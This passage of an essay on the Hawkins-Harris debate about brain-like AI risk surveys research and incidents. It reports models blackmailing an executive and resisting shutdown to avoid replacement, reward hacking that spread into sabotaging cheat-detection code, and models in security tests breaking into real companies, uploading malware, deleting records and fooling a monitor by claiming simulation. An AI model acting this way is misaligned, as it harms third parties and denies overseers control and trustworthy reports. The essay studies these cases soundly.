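Byrnes also divides the brain into two systems, but he does so by how each gets its content. His Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. His Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, and it sends the Learning Subsystem reward signals, among others. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason why the cortex of a squirrel or a human learns to do what suits its own species.

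The arrangement would explain why mammals process vision twice. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird of prey. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will store the pattern, so they can't connect those neurons to an escape response. The mouse therefore also has an inborn detector in the brainstem. Byrnes sees a similar pairing in fruit flies, whose brains send smell signals both to a region that learns and to one with inborn responses.

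Many scientists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes says the opponents include most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, and researchers who think evolution "pretrains" the cortex. If they are right, a full copy of a human cortex might include some inborn leanings. Hawkins's argument therefore depends on the cortex learning from scratch at least as much as Byrnes's does.

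But Byrnes draws on it to argue that all human motives, the admirable ones as well as hunger and lust, ultimately come from the steering system, a conclusion Hawkins would dislike. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, and others that drive parenting. Byrnes also points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly without being motivated by either. A machine that had learned Clay's model of ethics could be in the same position. Leaving out the old brain to get rid of greed and aggression would also leave out the sources of kindness.

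### Why thinking may need a reward

Byrnes's case against a neocortex with no motivation begins with a limit of learning by prediction. A system that learns this way strengthens ideas that predict correctly and discards those that don't. This works for "the cup will fall", which can turn out to be wrong, but not for "I will move my arm", because in a brain connected to an arm the prediction causes the movement and so comes true. The system therefore can't learn from predictive accuracy whether moving the arm was a good idea.

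The same goes for thoughts. The predictions "When I meet this kind of problem, I will break it into parts" and "I will go over the same failed step again" both come true whenever the thinker does what they describe. To prefer the first habit, the system needs some signal that only that habit was useful. This is partly why he became less enthusiastic about machines that only predict.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like machine would need motivation even earlier, to learn the right things. Without some inborn curiosity, it might not explore. With curiosity alone, it might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and never take an interest in people or technology. Human newborns seem to have brainstem circuits that draw their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes suspects engineers could switch off such drives later, once the machine had learned that seeking information helps with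 its other aims.

His argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a thinking machine must want to survive or to rule. A signal that rewards progress on a proof is much narrower than hunger or ambition. But a machine with such a signal still has some motivation, and engineers would have to find out what else it has learned from the signal.

### Reward signals in the cortex

Recordings from animals show that information about reward is widespread in the cortex. Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear (2006) trained rats to expect a drink after a flash of light. Neurons in the rats' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, came to mark when the drink was due. David Ottenheimer and colleagues (2023) taught mice that different smells meant different chances of a reward. They found neurons that tracked those chances in every cortical region they sampled, including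 motor cortex.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, is the largest survey so far. Twelve laboratories recorded more than 600,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen, and got sugar water if it turned the right way. Activity linked to movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to getting or missing the reward were also widespread. Some of the apparent reward activity may reflect the movements of licking and swallowing the sugar water.

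These findings count against the view that the cortex holds a value-neutral model of the world for other parts of the brain to use. In a living animal, that model includes values. But a reward response in the visual cortex doesn't mean that the visual cortex determines what is rewarding. Cells deep in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that helps to signal whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, and the cortex could learn from such signals without producing them. Hawkins can still say that motivation originates outside the cortex, although a faithful copy of the cortex would probably include the places where those signals arrive.

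### From brains to machines

Even a complete account of the human brain would not settle what a machine must be like. Thinking and wanting had to evolve together in an animal that could feed itself and breed, but programmers can keep them further apart. In MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, the reward is a separate part of the design, and Byrnes observes that if it were fixed at zero, the program would make random moves forever. This supports Hawkins's belief that engineers can choose what to put in a machine. It also makes Damasio's patients a poor guide to how a machine without emotions would behave, since a numerical score could serve the function that feelings serve in people.

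The same freedom lets programmers install drives that no animal has had. Byrnes expects that a drive to increase a bank balance, for example, would go wrong in the same way as the share-price goal he describes. Knowing that the machine had no hypothalamus would not help predict this.

Large language models are even further from the brain that Harris and Hawkins were arguing about. Their developers did not set out to copy the neocortex, and Byrnes attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitating what people have written. Through imitation, a model could pick up habits of reasoning that people had learned through reward, and could also pick up traces of what those people wanted.

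## Evidence from AI systems: tests and incidents

Hawkins wants a machine that does not learn by imitating people. His team calls its first version Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle, and anyone can download and change the code. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-wrote, reported Monty's first measured results.

Researchers tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty receives only a patch of the image, 64 pixels square, at a time, so it has to move the patch around an object to learn its shape. A "learning module", the software counterpart of a cortical column, stores what the patch detects at each location. To recognise an object later, the module scores many guesses about the object's identity and orientation, and adjusts the scores with every movement.

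After learning each object from 14 angles, Monty identified 98.6 per cent of objects correctly at those angles and 93 per cent at new ones. When the researchers also added noise and made every object the same bright blue, it identified 73.1 per cent. Hawkins had predicted that a machine built this way would learn quickly from little data, and Monty did so on this small task.

### Where Monty's goals come from

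Each learning module can also produce what the team calls a goal state, which at present is just a position for the sensor. Suppose Monty has traced a handle that could belong to a fork or a spoon. The module lines up its models of the two, finds the point where they differ most, and sends that position to the motor system as the sensor's next target. If several modules send goal states, the motor system follows the most confident one. The procedure needs no reward signal. In the version that follows surfaces like a fingertip, it raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent.

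So far this is what Hawkins said would happen. Monty looks for the difference between a fork and a spoon because programmers wrote a rule for doing so, and it has developed no other goals. But the goal states come from the learning module, the part modelled on the neocortex, and the team plans to give the modules much more to do. The Thousand Brains Project's *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion* describes how a job such as making coffee would pass between modules with models of the kitchen, the coffee machine and its power button, each setting goals for its own part. A person would still have to set the overall task. Even so, a module that works out the next step and requests it does more than the map in Hawkins's analogy.

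Monty is much too simple to show whether a capable machine of this kind would be safe. It can model a stapler but not how the stapler opens. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* proposes modeling moving parts by storing changes in a second reference frame, but only the models of static objects exist in code. The project's quarterly progress review *2026/04* (2026) lists a working prototype that connects Monty to a physics simulator. Clay told markellingsen, the scholar who had asked her about ethics, that the team was not yet stacking large numbers of modules to represent abstract ideas.

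Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, expect the principles behind Monty to apply to every later system as its intelligence grows. They may be right, but Monty's good behaviour is almost no evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. A machine can't resist being switched off unless it can represent the possibility that somebody might do it, and Monty has no model of people or of itself.

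In the Thousand Brains Project's *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Clay replied to a forum member who was worried about the dangers. She thought it unrealistic to expect a powerful technology to stay under one well-meaning organisation's control, so it was better to let everybody inspect it, find its faults and prepare defences. She added that people can trace how Monty reaches a conclusion far more easily than how a deep neural network does. The forum member replied that people had made the same argument about face recognition and image generators, and that the best-resourced companies and criminals had gained most. Clay accepted that open-sourcing doesn't solve every problem, but said that Monty "isn't anywhere near replacing someone's job", which leaves time to adapt. Clay's point about inspection is a good one, but Hawkins's case for safety relies on people choosing goals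 carefully, and an open licence lets anyone choose them.

### The machines that became powerful first

Hawkins told Sima that a chatbot "can only play back text based on what humans have written", and that it would always be limited unless it could move about and interact with the world. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said deep learning was great for automating tasks with plenty of data and a known answer, but he didn't think it could run a robot that had to improvise repairs on Mars.

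The remark about playing back text is now wrong. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems were new, so the models had no published solutions to play back.

Hawkins has a stronger case about how much data these models need. Monty learned its 77 objects from about a thousand views, whereas a language model trains on more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. But his complaint that the models can't interact with anything is becoming less accurate, because developers now let them run commands on a computer and use the results to choose the next step. Hawkins told Fridman that a virtual body moving around the internet would be enough for an intelligent machine, and this is close to that. A system can also do damage with a computer whether or not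 it understands objects such as coffee cups the way people do.

### How goals get into a machine with no old brain

Language models can acquire goals from the text they learn from and the scores they receive in training, even though they have no hypothalamus and did not evolve hunger or fear.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program adjusts it so that the word that actually came next becomes more likely. Much of what people write is about someone who wants something. To predict what a cornered politician will say next, a model has to represent, in some form, what cornered politicians try to achieve. It also learns from novels in which computers refuse to let anybody switch them off. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, but the patterns it learned from other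 characters remain.

Later training uses rewards. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, many times. A test or another model scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the model can pass the test by cheating, the training strengthens cheating. Byrnes warned of this kind of gap between a judge's rule and the result people want, and it can appear even in a system that doesn't copy the brain.

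### Blackmail in a made-up company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one test, the model had instructions to promote American competitiveness, then read emails saying that the company had changed direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair.

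Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the models almost never blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

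Some models also resorted to blackmail when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this well, because the models didn't need to avoid replacement to protect the goal. Imitation seems a better explanation, since people and fictional computers often fight being replaced.

The researchers acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. It left the model few options besides failure and harm, and it placed the information about the affair right beside the threat. They knew of no such case in real use. They also had Claude Opus 4 consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as play-acting, although the model's stated conclusion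 may not have determined its behaviour.

### Models that did not shut down

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test closer to the question Hawkins and Harris argued about. They gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown 79 times out of 100 without an instruction to allow it, and 7 times out of 100 with one. The team's larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and found rates of shutdown resistance as high as 97 per cent under some conditions.

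Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had said which mattered more. In its written reasoning, Gemini focused on completing the task and showed no attachment to its own existence. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time. Palisade found that clearer instructions also reduced resistance in its tests, though not always to zero.

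Ambiguity probably explains much of the result, which counts against the idea that these models have a general wish to live. This helps Hawkins less than it first appears, because he asked why anybody would design a machine that puts its first order above later ones, and these developers did so unintentionally. Russell's argument doesn't depend on a wish to live either, since his coffee robot resists being switched off only because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

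### Cheating that spread

The test of rewards most relevant to the dispute is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They took a model that had learned to predict text, gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

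The model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned privately about hiding its aims. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it carried out tasks.

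The researchers then repeated the training, this time telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat when they shouldn't are often dishonest in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating may have made it dishonest in those ways too. On this account, giving the model permission helped because cheating that is allowed isn't associated with other dishonesty.

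The experiment was limited in that the researchers supplied the documents about cheating, chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable, and could easily detect the misconduct that followed. Still, it is a clear case of training producing aims that its designers had not put there. Hawkins had told Fridman that an artificial neocortex would not develop desires spontaneously. This model was not an artificial neocortex, and its aims came from rewards rather than arising spontaneously, but the people who ran the training did not choose them.

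### Break-ins during security tests

Researchers built the settings for all these experiments to provoke trouble, but in 2026 real companies were affected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure about its own models nine days earlier. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and gave a less forgiving explanation.

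In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside contractor had left the connection open by mistake. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

The most worrying behavior came from Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to the public library from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to pay for something it needed. It did all this to complete a test exercise, which makes it an example of instrumental convergence on a very small scale.

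Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later reran the model from points in the middle of the episode with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model was then more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

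Other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company, and deleted some of its records. The model was much less likely to proceed when given added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model concluded that it had found a complete replica of the internet. It stopped at once when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

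Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Some of the models had tried to abandon the task. These findings suggest recklessness more than rebellion. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answers. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems also missed the Mythos 5 incident in a later trial, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

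Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but the contractor may not be the only problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

### How much the failures show

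Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training runs for similar cases and found only the same four. This is reassuring, but the search began with signs of internet access, so it didn't cover every kind of misconduct. The models were also running without the safeguards that customers get, and their task was to break into computers. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible, though Anthropic sells the models. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

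In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was correct, so nobody can be sure what they would do on a real network.

Companies sometimes discover a fault only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that none of its checks before release had tracked sycophancy. Hawkins could reasonably reply that engineers recognised the fault and recalled the product, as a carmaker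 would.

The search for a cause of the Mythos 5 incident also gives him some support. Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's biased reading of the evidence, but reported that such bias had generally decreased across its released models over time. In a separate test, adding more training exercises designed to teach good conduct also reduced the bias. But by then the company knew which fault to look for. Its tests before release had not revealed what Mythos 5 would do, because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

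People have continued to misuse AI, as Hawkins said they would. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse.

### What each man can claim

Harris can fairly say that harmful conduct has appeared in machines without any evolved drives. Nobody gave Mythos 5 aggression or a fear of death, but it harmed strangers to complete an exercise. He can add that its makers, who understood the mechanism far better than he does, misinterpreted the incident in their first report. That weakens Hawkins's complaint that Harris was relying on intuition while Hawkins understood the machine.

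Hawkins can fairly say that none of this came close to threatening humanity's survival. In his "Sorcerer's Apprentice" scenario, a machine ignores new orders. The models in the break-ins were given no new orders to ignore, though they carried on when a careful person would have stopped. They controlled only a few accounts and some stolen passwords, and their makers could switch them off.

He can also say that these are not the machines he described. A language model learns from the writing of people who have old brains, so it is not surprising if it picks up some of the old brain's habits. Monty learns from physical objects such as mugs and spoons. Its successors would avoid that source of trouble if they never learned from human writing, but Clay hopes they will eventually use language too. Leadholm and colleagues write that Monty could also use reinforcement learning, which trains a system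 through reward, but they leave that to future research.
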